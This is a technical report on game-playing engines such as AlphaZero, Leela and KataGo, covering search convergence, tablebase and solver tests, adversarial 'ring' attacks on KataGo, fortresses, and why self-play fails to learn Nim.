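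*Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (Neumann and Gros, 2022) found similar laws for Connect Four and Pentago. If these also hold for chess and Go, which the paper did not test, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero could have become stronger with the same training compute by using networks up to a hundred times larger. But smaller networks have an advantage in timed games, because the engine can run more simulations.

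Training may need less search than AlphaZero used. The Gumbel version of MuZero had already learned 9×9 Go with two simulations per move. Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer (2026), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play*, removed tree search from training entirely. For each position in a self-play game, their program evaluates the position after every legal move and trains the network to predict the best result for the side to move. This applies the minimax formula one ply at a time, so correct values spread backwards from finished games over many rounds of training. AlphaZero instead trains its value on the final result of each game, which may depend on later mistakes.

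In games with exact solutions, including Connect Four and 7×7 Hex, the simpler method learned more accurate values than AlphaZero from the same number of training positions. A player that looked one ply ahead with these values was competitive with AlphaZero's full search and used much less computation.

Othello and 9×9 Go are too large for an exact check. In both games, MiniZero, an existing AlphaZero-style program, played better with the new value network than without it, using the same number of simulations. Search during the game was still useful for turning accurate values into good moves. The method has not yet been shown to work in chess or on the full Go board.

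### Look-ahead inside the network

A network that runs only once per move may still look ahead in its internal calculations. The older Leela network is a transformer with 15 layers. It keeps a list of numbers for each of the 64 squares, and every layer updates these lists. Parts of each layer called attention heads pass information between squares.

Jenner and colleagues looked for future moves in these numbers. They chose about 22,500 puzzles that this network solved but a weaker one did not, each with a single winning line at least three plies long. In one of them, White gives up a knight on g6, a black pawn takes it, and White's rook checkmates from h4. The knight move works only because of the rook move two plies later.

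The first experiment tested whether the network uses information about that later move. The researchers altered the position slightly, for example by moving one piece, so that the winning move no longer worked, and ran the network on the altered position. They then ran it on the original position, but replaced the numbers for one square in one layer with those from the altered run. If this spoils the network's answer, the answer depended on information in the original numbers.

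In the tenth layer, replacing the numbers for the square where the third ply lands, h4 in the example, reduced the odds of the correct move by as much, on average, as a drop in probability from 50% to 13%. Of the 61 squares not involved in the alteration or the two moves, the most damaging had less than a third as large an effect, measured on a logarithmic scale.

Jenner and colleagues then found an attention head that often passes information from the landing square of the third ply to that of the first. About 1.5 million numbers in the network control such connections, and they set just one of them to zero. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, this did at least as much damage as lowering the correct move's probability from 50% to 18%.

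Finally, they trained a probe, a small separate model that predicts the third ply from the network's internal numbers. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a probe trained on a copy of the network with random weights. A probe shows only that the information is present, not that the network uses it, but the two interventions show that it does, at least in these puzzles.

Jenner and colleagues chose positions where looking ahead is especially useful, and they followed only one line of play in each. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found signs of look-ahead to the fifth and seventh plies too, although the signs for the seventh were faint. In puzzles with two good lines, disturbing the squares of one line often made the network choose the other. This suggests that the network considers more than one continuation, though that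 falls well short of searching thousands of positions.

Sandmann and colleagues calculated which move the network would play if it stopped after each layer. In many puzzles, an intermediate layer gave the winning move the highest probability, but later layers replaced it, usually with a quieter move. The network still showed signs of look-ahead in these puzzles. It solved 71.7% of them when Sandmann and colleagues adjusted its internal numbers to counteract its learned preference for safe play.

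In 97% of these puzzles, the network's value estimate was better after the winning move than after the move it chose, so comparing values one ply ahead would have ruled out the mistake almost every time. A single pass runs through a fixed number of layers, so the network cannot spend longer on a hard position, while a tree search can continue until time runs out.

### Could a network store perfect play?

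A larger network could store more knowledge and do more calculation in one pass. But there are 4.8×10⁴⁴ legal chess positions, and even the largest searchless networks above have only between 10⁸ and 10⁹ parameters. At 16 bits per parameter, the network of Monroe and colleagues holds about 3×10⁹ bits, so each bit would have to encode the results of about 10³⁵ positions. Ordinary compression achieves far less. The checkers database, for example, stores only about 20 positions per bit.

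This comparison doesn't rule out a network that plays perfectly without search, because the results of chess positions all follow from a short list of rules. If the results followed no pattern, a network of practical size would almost certainly be unable to store them, since there are vastly more ways to label 10⁴⁴ positions as won, drawn or lost than there are such networks. As de Man pointed out, even a tiny computer could work out any result from the rules, given unlimited time. Perfect play therefore needs little information, and the difficulty is producing the answer quickly. A single pass of Monroe and colleagues' network takes about 7.6 billion arithmetic operations. Nobody knows whether any calculation of that length, or even a million times longer, can give the right answer in every chess position.

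Nim can be solved with a short rule that combines the binary digits of the pile sizes, so a small network can play it perfectly without storing any positions. But self-play does not necessarily find such a rule, and this report later uses Nim as an example of that failure.

Garrido Merchán (2026), in *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games*, tested how well play in other games can be compressed into general rules. He had a language model write every weight of a network from the rules of a game, with no training, and checked the small games against exact solutions. Where the model's general rules gave wrong moves, a table of exceptions corrected them. Nim needed no exceptions, Connect Four on a reduced board needed about 7 per thousand positions, and tic-tac-toe needed about 18. For two simple chess endgames, the only exact network was a complete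 table with one entry per position.

These numbers describe only what the language model managed to write, and a perfect network could be smaller. Wythoff's game, a relative of Nim, has a known formula based on the golden ratio, yet what the model wrote for it needed 890 exceptions per thousand positions. The chess endgames may also have shorter solutions that nobody has found.

Jones's results for Hex are more encouraging. Each step up in board size multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by about seven. Going from 8×8 to 9×9 adds 17 points, which multiplies the number of ways to fill the board by 3¹⁷, or about 130 million. If the programs had been memorizing positions, the compute needed should have risen far faster. However, the programs also searched, and their Elo ratings reflect perfect results only in the games they played.

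In complexity theory, the precise version of this question is whether networks could judge every position correctly if each n×n board had its own network and network size grew only polynomially with n. Chess on n×n boards is EXPTIME-complete, so no single fast algorithm works for all sizes. But this does not rule out such networks, because each one may have its own weights, and those weights could contain the results of an enormous earlier calculation.

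P/poly is the class of problems that such families of small circuits can solve. Small perfect networks exist for every board size exactly when P/poly contains all of EXPTIME, also written EXP. Whether it does is a long-standing open question, and most theorists expect that it does not. If it does, small networks could also choose the best move, because finding that move takes at most exponential time.

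Even then, somebody would have to find the weights. No deterministic method could do this in polynomial time for every board size, because the method and the network together would be a polynomial-time algorithm for n×n chess, and none exists. The theory sets no such limit for the ordinary 8×8 board. Some network plays 8×8 chess perfectly, but nobody knows whether the smallest one would fit on a laptop or need more memory than anyone could build.

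## Does more search always lead to the best move?

Given unlimited time, the kind of search AlphaZero uses finds the best move. But this can take more simulations than any computer could run, and before it finds that move, a longer search may choose a worse move than a shorter one.

### What the theorem guarantees

The best-known guarantee is for UCT, the ancestor of PUCT. UCT also follows the move with the highest sum of average value and bonus, but its bonus contains no prior:

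C · √(ln N(s) / N(s,a)).

*Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning* (Kocsis and Szepesvári, 2006) introduced UCT and proved that, in problems with a single decision-maker, its chance of choosing a wrong move falls to zero as the number of simulations grows. In the paper's tests on random two-player game trees, UCT converged to the minimax move. Shah, Xie and Xu later proposed a "corrected" UCT with better convergence properties, according to *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2022).

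The guarantee requires the search to keep visiting every move without limit. A move the search stopped visiting would keep its last average, which might be wrong because the search had not yet found a reply many plies down. In UCT, ln N(s) grows without bound, so the bonus of a neglected move eventually outweighs any lead another move has. But bad moves must also get a shrinking share of the visits, or they would distort the averages higher up the tree.

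PUCT meets both conditions in a finite game if every move has a positive prior. Take a position where every move ends the game, and a move that is worse than the best one by Δ. PUCT follows the worse move only when its bonus is at least Δ, so its number of visits n stays at about

c · P · √N / Δ

or less. As with the two slot machines earlier, this limit grows with N but shrinks as a share of all visits. The position's average therefore approaches the result of its best move. The same then holds one ply earlier, and so on back to the start, as in backward induction. A move with a prior of exactly zero breaks the argument, because it never gets a bonus.

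The guarantee requires a great many simulations. Kocsis and Szepesvári tested UCT on random trees with two moves per position and up to 20 plies, or up to eight moves and 8 plies. The number of simulations it needed grew roughly like b^(d/2), where b is the number of moves per position and d is the depth in plies. Alpha-beta with perfect move ordering grows at the same rate, and in chess it would have to search around 10⁶² lines. UCT needed fewer simulations if an occasional wrong move was acceptable.

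### A tree where the search almost never finishes

*Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* (Coquelin and Munos, 2007) describes a tree in which UCT does far worse. In the 20-step version, a single player can stop or go on at each of up to 20 decisions. Stopping at the first decision gives a reward of 0.95, stopping at the second gives 0.90, and so on down to 0 at the last. Going on all 20 times gives a reward of 1, so the player should never stop.

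Until the search has reached the end once, going on always looks at least 0.05 worse than stopping. The search therefore goes on only when the bonus makes up the difference. This has two consequences. It must have stopped at each decision more often than it went on, so the number of visits at least doubles with each step back towards the start. And the logarithm of the number of visits to one decision must be at least the number of visits to the next one divided by 800. Together, these conditions mean that UCT needs more than 10^(10¹¹) simulations to reach the end for the first time. (Coquelin and Munos's own figure of 10¹⁵⁶⁸³⁷ is for a variant with a larger bonus, and it does not follow, because their derivation contains a wrong exponent.)

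PUCT's bonus grows faster than UCT's, but by the same reasoning it would still need more than 10⁷⁰⁰ simulations with equal priors and c = 1.5. A network that gave "go on" a high prior at every step would fix this, but the solution would then come from the network, not the guarantee. A chess combination poses the same problem if each of its moves looks worse than a safe alternative until the last one.

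### Shallow traps in chess

UCT also misses much shorter lines in chess. Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman studied these search traps in *On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning* (2010). A level-5 trap is a move after which the opponent can force a win within five plies. In 200 grandmaster games, roughly 12% of the positions after 47 plies contained a trap of level 5 or less. Such traps are rare in Go, where a game seldom ends abruptly.

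A minimax search finds a level-5 trap by looking six plies ahead. Ramanujan and colleagues started UCT in the position after the losing move, so that every simulation went through it. UCT quickly found the correct value of −1 for level-3 traps, but for levels 5 and 7 its estimate generally stayed above −0.15, even with ten times as many simulations as the number of positions minimax had to examine. For level-5 traps, nearly 70% of the simulations went deeper than five plies, exploring continuations that were irrelevant because the win could already be forced by then.

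These experiments predate learned networks. If a network gives the winning replies high priors, PUCT searches them first. AlphaZero could not have beaten Stockfish if it regularly fell into traps this shallow. But PUCT can still fall into them when the network gives the winning reply a low prior.

### How long a good move waits for its first visit

UCT tries every move once before it repeats any, but under PUCT a move with a low prior has to wait, as in the earlier example with three moves. Suppose now that the favourite has a prior of 0.9, has received nearly all N visits so far, and has an average value 0.2 higher than the value the search assumes for an unvisited move. With c = 1.5, the favourite's bonus is about 1.35/√N. An unvisited move with prior P has a bonus of 1.5 · P · √N, so it gets its first visit when

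1.5 · P · √N = 0.2 + 1.35/√N.

| Prior of the unvisited move | Simulations before its first visit | Time at 80,000 simulations per second |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | about 330 | 0.004 seconds |
| 0.001 | about 19,500 | 0.24 seconds |
| 0.0001 | about 1.8 million | 22 seconds |

For very small priors, the wait is close to (0.2 / 1.5P)². A prior ten times smaller therefore makes the wait about a hundred times longer, and doubling the favourite's lead makes it four times longer.

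The calculation assumes that c stays constant and that the favourite keeps both its lead and nearly all the visits. AlphaZero raises c slowly during long searches, which shortens the longest waits. Engines also differ in the value they assume for unvisited moves. If the search finds a problem with the favourite, the favourite's lead shrinks and the engine tries the other move earlier.

A few seconds matters little in a tournament game, but the waits multiply when a plan needs two unlikely moves. Suppose both moves have a prior of 0.01, the opponent's reply between them is obvious, and the line is rated 0.2 worse than the favourite until the second move is played. The search must then visit the first move about 330 times before it tries the second. Because the first move gets so few visits, reaching that number takes about 20 million simulations, or four minutes at AlphaZero's 2017 speed.

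### How averaging can make a longer search worse

A search may visit the right move and still not identify it as the best. Nguyen and Ramanujan studied this with artificial games that have only wins and losses. In the hardest version, a player in a winning position always has exactly one move that keeps the win. Suppose every position has two moves, one player has a winning position, and a search spreads its visits evenly. The table gives the share of positions at each depth that are won for that player.

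| Plies after the move | After the winning move | After the losing move |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 1 | 100% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 3 | 75% | 62.5% |
| 4 | 37.5% | 31.25% |

The difference between the columns halves with every ply. After ten plies it is about a tenth of a percentage point, so the average over the deepest positions is nearly the same for a win as for a loss, even if every position is evaluated correctly. Minimax with perfect evaluations would avoid this problem because it ignores bad replies instead of averaging over them.

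Real searches don't spread their visits evenly, but Nguyen and Ramanujan's proof that more search makes UCT worse even with perfect evaluations requires an unrealistic amount of exploration. With 10,000 simulations, the exploration constant C would have to be about 230,000. Their experiments used ordinary constants and imperfect evaluations, with 500 games for each setting and between 10 and 100,000 simulations. When every wrong move lost, more search led to worse decisions in every setting. When 90% of wrong moves lost, this happened mainly with many moves per position and a lot of exploration, and when 50% lost, it almost disappeared. Alpha-beta search had the same problem in games with a high share of losing moves, since imperfect evaluations can mislead minimax too.

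None of this contradicts the convergence theorem, which only describes what happens as the amount of search approaches infinity. It is less clear whether any of this matters in chess. Nguyen and Ramanujan used deep Stockfish searches to judge positions and found that in 40% to 50% of those they sampled, more than 90% of the alternatives to the best move changed the result. But they counted every position as a win or a loss, although many chess positions are draws, and their UCT had no learned priors. Tests on positions with known results are better evidence.

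### Leela against the tablebases

Tablebases make such a test possible in chess. Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, ran Leela Chess Zero on every three- and four-piece position in nine types of endgame, except those where every legal move leads to the same result. They counted a move as a mistake if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. They used a strong network from May 2021 and a weak one from early in the same training run.

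With the strong network and 400 simulations, Leela made no mistakes in the three-piece endgames. The four-piece endgames contain about 20.6 million positions. This table shows the total number of mistakes across all six types.

| Simulations | Mistakes, weak network | Mistakes, strong network | Error rate, strong network |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2,061,880 | 47,581 | 0.23% |
| 400 | 171,936 | 714 | 0.0035% |
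| 800 | 115,659 | 249 | 0.0012% |
| 1,600 | 79,991 | 89 | 0.0004% |

Training and search both help a great deal. The strong network made fewer mistakes without search than the weak one made with 1,600 simulations. Search also removed a larger share of the strong network's mistakes, because that network supplied better candidate moves and value estimates.

Haque's (2021) master's thesis, also titled *On the Road to Perfection?*, extended the test to a harder five-piece endgame, queen and rook against queen. The strong network alone was wrong in 1.86% of 830,716 sampled positions, and the search with 1,600 simulations was wrong in 0.028%. That is more than 60 times the error rate for four pieces.

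In most positions where the search was wrong, the network's first choice was wrong too. In a few, the network's first choice was right and the search abandoned it. One example has a white king on a3 and pawn on d2 against a black king on b1 and pawn on g7. White wins by pushing the pawn to d4. The network gave this move a prior of 0.356 and the drawing king move to b3 a prior of 0.348, so Leela played correctly without search. But the network valued the position after the king move at 0.146 and after the pawn move at 0.105. With 400, 800 and 1,600 simulations, Leela chose the king move.

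The search switches to a different move because the prior matters less as visits accumulate, and the choice then depends on the average of the network's value estimates. Errors in these estimates would largely cancel out over many visits if they were independent, but similar positions tend to have similar errors. If the network undervalues a whole family of positions, more visits only give a more precise average of estimates that are too low.

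In the pawn endgame, the error ends once enough of the search reaches positions that the network evaluates correctly. Both sides promote, White first, and White then wins the new black queen with a series of checks. The network's estimate stays near 0 until close to the end of this line, about 15 plies after the first pawn move, where it jumps to 0.99. If the pawn move's average had otherwise stayed at 0.105 and the other move's at 0.146, about one in twenty visits to the pawn move would have had to reach such positions to put it ahead. In the actual search, the pawn move's average jumped at about 2,200 simulations, and Leela played the move from 2,700 on.

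The delay can be much longer. In one five-piece position from Haque's thesis, White is in check and can win with either a rook move or a king move. Leela chose the winning rook move with up to 36 simulations, then switched to moves that only draw. It found the winning king move after 80,187 simulations. Stopping the search at 50,000 simulations would therefore have produced a worse move than stopping at 30.

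AlphaZero's search improves on the network's priors only if the values are good enough, as *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) states. The Gumbel version guarantees improvement, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls unusual among variants of MCTS, but this guarantee also depends on good enough values.

### KataGo against an exact solver

Go has no tablebases, but some late endgames can be solved exactly. When safe stones divide the board into separate regions, a solver can analyse each region on its own and combine the results. Husna and Müller (2025), in *Analysing KataGo*, used such a solver to test KataGo on 22 problems from a book by Elwyn Berlekamp and David Wolfe. In each problem, White moves first and wins by half a point with perfect play. They also tested it on 22 versions of these problems with clearer boundaries between the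 regions, 126 positions from perfect games, and 371 positions based on simplified versions of one large problem.

| Test set | Positions | Correct, strong network alone | Correct, with 100 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original problems | 22 | 58.2% | 73.6% |
| Modified problems | 22 | 61.8% | 77.3% |
| Perfect games | 126 | 94.3% | 98.3% |
| Simplified versions | 371 | 99.6% | 99.7% |

The last two sets are easier, partly because many of their positions have four to ten winning moves, while most of the original problems have one or two. Playing against the solver, KataGo kept the win in 90.8% of the positions from perfect games.

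Husna and Müller then doubled the number of visits ten times, from 100 to 102,400. A weaker network kept improving but reached only about 60% on the original and modified problems. The strong network improved at first and then got worse. With 22 problems in a set, a few positions can account for such a change, so this is weak evidence of a general trend, though the individual cases are clearer.

In one of the modified problems, four moves win. KataGo found one of them at around 1,600 visits but switched to a losing move in deeper searches. It estimated high winning chances for both winning and losing moves, which gave the search little basis for choosing between them. In an original problem with a single winning move, KataGo still preferred a losing move after more than 200,000 visits and put White's chances below 40% whatever White played. Husna and Müller found that the network misjudges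 long corridors, which are narrow strips of territory. A move in a corridor may be worth only slightly more than a simple capture elsewhere, but that difference decides the game when the margin is about half a point.

### From endgames to whole games

These tests do not give an error rate for whole games, and in some ways they make the engines look more accurate than they are. A search from a four-piece position often reaches a position whose result is obvious, but a search from a typical middlegame almost never does. Haque and colleagues also counted any move that kept the win as correct, so an engine that shuffled its pieces in a won position without ever giving mate would have a perfect score.

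In other ways the tests are too harsh. The tablebases contain every legal arrangement of the pieces, including many that would never arise between strong players and that Leela hardly saw in training. In a tournament, an engine can look up such endings instead of searching them. Husna and Müller's hardest problems depend on half a point, while many real games of Go have a larger margin. Leela's networks have also improved since 2021, so its error rates are probably lower today.

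No exact answer is available for a full chess or Go position, so researchers usually take a longer search by a strong engine as the standard, as Nguyen and Ramanujan did with Stockfish. This catches mistakes that more search corrects but misses any that the longer search also makes, as with the Go problem KataGo still got wrong after 200,000 visits.

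## Which games and positions do learned engines still get wrong?

An opponent can expose an engine's mistakes by beating it, without knowing the perfect move. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat one fixed version of KataGo, the strongest Go engine that anyone could download.

### An opponent built to beat one engine

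The second program, called the adversary, learns much as AlphaZero does, with two changes. It plays its training games against a frozen copy of KataGo and learns only from its own moves. When its search reaches a position where KataGo is to move, it takes the reply from KataGo's policy network. The researchers therefore needed to run KataGo's network on any position, but they did not need its weights. The adversary trained first against early, weak versions of KataGo, then against stronger ones that searched more.

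The first adversary, trained with about 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo, won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search. It won because KataGo passed too early. Go ends when both players pass, and under the Tromp–Taylor rules a player gets no points for empty territory that an enemy stone also touches. KataGo had estimated its chance of winning at more than 99.5% and passed while a few hopeless enemy stones still stood in its territory. The adversary then passed as well, so most of that territory counted for neither player.

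A few simulations of search removed most of this weakness. Wang and colleagues also removed it entirely by forbidding KataGo to pass while the result could still change, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 test games. They then trained another adversary against the corrected engine, and it exploited a more serious weakness.

### The ring

The new adversary starts a small group that looks dead. KataGo surrounds it with stones that join into a ring. The adversary then slowly surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. In one game that an expert on the team analysed, KataGo could have saved its ring until move 189, with moves that a player with a few months' experience might find. In such games, KataGo typically put its winning chances above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

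David Wu, KataGo's developer, suggested that the network has learned a local rule for deciding whether a group will survive, and that this rule fails on large groups. Wang and colleagues tested how much the ring matters by changing one or two stones to break it without changing the safety of any group, the best moves or who was ahead. Many versions of KataGo's network evaluated the two boards completely differently. Their calculations diverged in a few places deep in the network, but not in the earlier layers.

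The adversary beat KataGo even when KataGo ran far more than the roughly 128 simulations per move (which its developers call visits) that are enough for it to beat any human.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer.

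The adversary is nevertheless a bad Go player. It played more than 2,300 games on the KGS Go server and earned a rank of about 17 kyu, which is beginner's level. Elo ratings cannot represent these results. The adversary's 97.3% win rate against KataGo corresponds to a lead of about 620 points, and KataGo is hundreds of points above the best professionals, yet novices beat the adversary.

### A human uses the machine's method

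Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team and a strong amateur, studied the adversary's games and learned to build the trap by hand. Playing without computer help, Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a customised KataGo and the strongest program available on KGS at the time. Pelrine also won after giving it three, five and nine free stones at the start. With nine stones, a human professional would be practically certain to beat any opponent. Pelrine also beat KataGo and Leela Zero, another open-source Go engine, when each used 100,000 visits per move.

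The method has four parts:

1. Set up a small inside group and let the engine surround it.
2. Surround the engine's ring loosely.
3. Make the capture certain before the engine defends.
4. Secure enough of the rest of the board that capturing the ring wins the game.

Other players have since repeated this against several engines, including Facebook's ELF OpenGo and Tencent's FineArt. The adversary program transferred less well, winning 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo without further training. That is still more than the best human players could expect to win.

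### Does more search see the danger?

Wang and colleagues took ten games that KataGo had lost at 1,600 visits and found the last position in each from which it could still have won. With a larger search of 500,000 visits, KataGo chose a winning move in eight of the ten positions.

But those games came from an adversary trained only against opponents that searched lightly. After it trained further against opponents using up to 131,072 visits, the capture came on average about 8.4 moves after KataGo's last chance, up from 6.4, and the positions were more complicated. Wang and colleagues then picked five games that KataGo had lost at 1 million visits per move, went back to its last chance in each and gave it a billion visits. It chose a losing move in all five.

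As in Leela's pawn endgame, the estimate can change only once enough visits get past the positions the network misjudges. Here the search has to reach the capture itself, and the adversary learned to make the capture happen more moves later.

### Three attempts at a repair

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences and trained a new adversary against each improved engine.

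KataGo's developer had already tried the most obvious defence. Since December 2022, a small share of KataGo's training games, at first 0.08% and later a few tenths of a percent, has started from positions with rings. These networks defended well against the original adversary. But *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the work by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that a retrained adversary won 65% of its games against the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536. The developer then added positions from the new attacks to the training, and Tseng and colleagues found another adversary that beat the May 2024 network.

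The second defence was nine rounds of alternating training. In each round, KataGo trained against the latest adversary until KataGo stopped improving, and then the adversary trained against the new KataGo. The final KataGo beat all the adversaries it had trained against, but not the one from the last round. An adversary that had not trained against the intermediate versions also won 81% of its games at 512 visits, with less than 5% as much training compute as KataGo. It won only 4% at 4,096 visits, so this defence made attacks harder for an opponent starting afresh.

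The third defence used a transformer instead of a convolutional network. KataGo's convolutional network combines information from neighbouring points layer by layer, so it might be prone to learning a local rule like the one Wu described. A transformer can connect distant points directly. Tseng and colleagues trained a transformer-based Go engine from scratch, and at 32,768 visits it played at about the level of top humans.

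| Defence | New adversary's win rate at 65,536 visits |
|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 network | 27% |
| Ring positions in training, May 2024 network | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Transformer | 78% |

These numbers show that none of the defences worked, but they cannot be used to rank the defences, because each engine faced a different adversary with a different amount of training. The transformer result makes it unlikely that convolution is the cause, and Tseng and colleagues consider self-play training a likely remaining candidate.

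Nearly all of the new attacks used a ring, but changed its size or the group inside it. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer confirmed this for the attack on the transformer and the one with an 81% win rate. Humans find these rings about equally easy to handle, but the networks had to learn each kind separately.

A different attack, the "gift" adversary, won 91% of its games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, though it did much worse against deeper search. It steers the game into a position where KataGo gives away two stones for no reason, playing as if it could then capture one back. The superko rule forbids that capture because it would recreate an earlier board, and a dead group of the adversary's comes back to life. KataGo makes this mistake even though its network receives a list of the moves that superko forbids.

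### Positions beyond the search horizon

This can also happen without an adversary if the decisive moves lie deeper than the search reaches. *Impartial Games* (Zhou and Riis, 2022) describes a position from a game between Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero in which White could force mate in five moves. Leela missed the mate after examining more than a million positions, though an alpha-beta search would normally find it almost at once. The network gave the right first move a prior of 16.5%, enough for the search to try it immediately, so the search must have gone wrong at a later move.

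That mate was at least within reach. Fortresses are harder, because there is nothing at the end of the line to find. A fortress is a formation that the stronger side can never break, however much material it has. The Penrose Institute, founded by the physicist Roger Penrose, published an extreme example in 2017:

- White has a king on e2 and pawns on a2, b3, c4 and c6.
- Black has a king on a6, a queen on a5, rooks on a4 and b5, bishops on e5, f4 and g3, and pawns on a7, b6, c5, b4 and a3.

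Shannon's piece values give Black 33 points against 4, not counting the kings. Yet White can draw by moving only the king, keeping it on light squares. Black's queen, rooks and pawns are stuck behind each other and behind White's pawns. The black king's only free square is b7, which White's pawn on c6 guards. Black's three bishops can move, but they are all on dark squares, so they can never attack White's king or pawns.

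A search cannot use this argument because it evaluates positions one at a time. Black is far ahead in all of them, and a lead like that almost always won in the network's training games. If the network returns −0.95 for White every time, the average of a million such values is −0.95, and so is their minimax value.

Only reaching the end of the game would give the search a different evaluation. In the search, Black avoids a draw by repetition because every other move seems to keep a winning advantage, and with three bishops Black has a great many ways to do so. A draw under the fifty-move rule is 100 plies away. Even with only two moves to consider at each ply, there would be about 10³⁰ lines of that length. AlphaZero's network receives the move count as an input, so its estimate may drift towards 0 late in the fifty moves, but this doesn't help at the start.

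The wrong estimate can turn a draw into a loss. White can capture either rook at once, which reduces the material deficit by five points and may look like an improvement. Black recaptures, the queen gets out, and White loses. An engine playing the stronger side may head for a fortress because it expects to win there.

In *Diversifying AI* (2023), Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues trained a group of AlphaZero players together to solve such puzzles, rewarding them for playing differently from one another. The group solved twice as many difficult puzzles as a single AlphaZero, including positions of Penrose's type, and more than a less varied group. Players that handle positions differently make different mistakes, so one may find a move that the others undervalue. During a game, however, the program must also decide which player to follow. When Zahavy and colleagues picked the player for each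 opening, the team gained about 50 Elo points over AlphaZero, a far less dramatic improvement than on the puzzles.

### Nim: a short rule that self-play misses

Penrose's position has a short proof that search cannot find. Nim has a short solution for the whole game. Two players take turns removing one or more counters from one of the heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins.

A Nim position can be solved by writing the heap sizes in binary and counting the ones in each column. The player to move is losing if every column has an even number of ones, and winning otherwise. With heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, the eights, twos and ones columns have odd counts, so the player to move can win by reducing the heap of 9 to 2.

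| Heap | 8s | 4s | 2s | 1s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Number of ones | 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

Three columns are odd, so the player to move can win by changing the 8s, 2s and 1s digits of one heap to make them even. In the heap of 9, this changes 1001 to 0010, which is 2. The only winning move is therefore to take seven counters from that heap.

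The rule always works. If all columns are even, any move changes one heap and makes at least one column odd. If some columns are odd, the player picks a heap with a one in the leftmost odd column and switches its digits in all the odd columns, which makes every column even. The leftmost switched digit goes from one to zero, so the heap gets smaller and the move is legal. The empty board has only even columns, so a player who always leaves even columns eventually takes the last counter.

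Zhou and Riis trained an AlphaZero-style program on Nim boards whose heaps start with 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 and so on. They compared the value network's predictions of the winner with the mathematical rule that determines who wins.

| Heaps | Positions | Correct judgments by the value network |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,840 | about 90% |
| 6 | 46,080 | just over 60% |
| 7 | 645,120 | about 50%, the same as guessing |

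With seven heaps, the policy network was hardly better than choosing moves at random either. The program still got better at beating its earlier versions, and its Elo rating against them rose for hundreds of rounds of training before levelling off.

The program made mistakes even with five heaps. In the example above, the policy network assigned 97.4% probability to taking eight counters from the heap of 9, which loses. The search visited the winning move once in its first 65,536 simulations and about nine times in four million. The value network must have misjudged the position after the winning move, because a correct value from that one visit would have made the move look best by far. In a six-heap position with heaps of 1, 3, 3, 5, 4 and 10, the program also favored losing moves at first, but the search found the right one within 65,536 simulations.

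On the starting board with seven heaps, the value network rated every move at close to 0, so the search had nothing to go on. After four million simulations, taking seven from the heap of 11 and eleven from the heap of 13, both of which win, had 1.15% and 0.65% of the visits. (Zhou and Riis list taking seven from the heap of 9 as a third winning move, but the rule says three.)

The difficulty comes from parity, which is whether a number is odd or even. Part of a Go or chess board is usually enough to suggest who is ahead, but covering a small part of a Nim position can remove every clue, since the hidden counters may change any column from even to odd. Learning some positions therefore helps a network little with similar ones.

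Zhou and Riis tested this explanation in two experiments with five heaps. They first replaced the networks with tables that keep a separate entry for every position, and the policy became about twice as accurate. They then changed the rules so that each player could take counters only from certain heaps. The best strategy in this new game is to take one counter at a time, and the program learned it within ten rounds. The second result is weaker evidence, because the new game is easier in every way.

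Search can correct a policy network's error, as it did in a chess position that Zhou and Riis built to behave like a small game of Nim. Leela's policy network gave a losing pawn move a probability of 50.4% and the winning move 20.7%. But its value network estimated a 90% chance of success for the winning move and 18% for the losing one, and the search found the winning move after examining three positions.

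This does not prove that self-play cannot learn Nim. Zhou and Riis used a small network that reads the counters in order, and they say that designs better suited to the game might do better. Queen Mary University of London's *NIM*, a page about later work by Riis, reports that a network can learn a simpler rule if it also sees the previous position. If all columns were even before the opponent's move, the odd columns now come from the one heap that changed, so the network only has to look at that heap.

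### What self-play leaves out

In all these cases, the network learns from the positions that its own games reach and has to extrapolate to the rest. Self-play helps least where both players make the same mistake. If neither copy of KataGo can attack a ring, neither loses games by failing to defend one, so the training games lack the results that would correct the mistake. In theory, idealised forms of self-play approach a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but this does not apply to a real program after limited training.

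Zhou and Riis distinguish a champion, which gets the best result from the usual starting position, from an expert, which plays correctly in every position. Suppose a game of Nim starts with one heap of 2 and a hundred heaps of 1. The first player wins by taking the whole heap of 2. After that, every move takes one heap, so neither player can make a mistake. A program needs to know only that first move to be a champion, but to be an expert it must also work out whether the number of heaps left is odd or even whenever the heap of 2 is still there. Self-play does little to teach it this.

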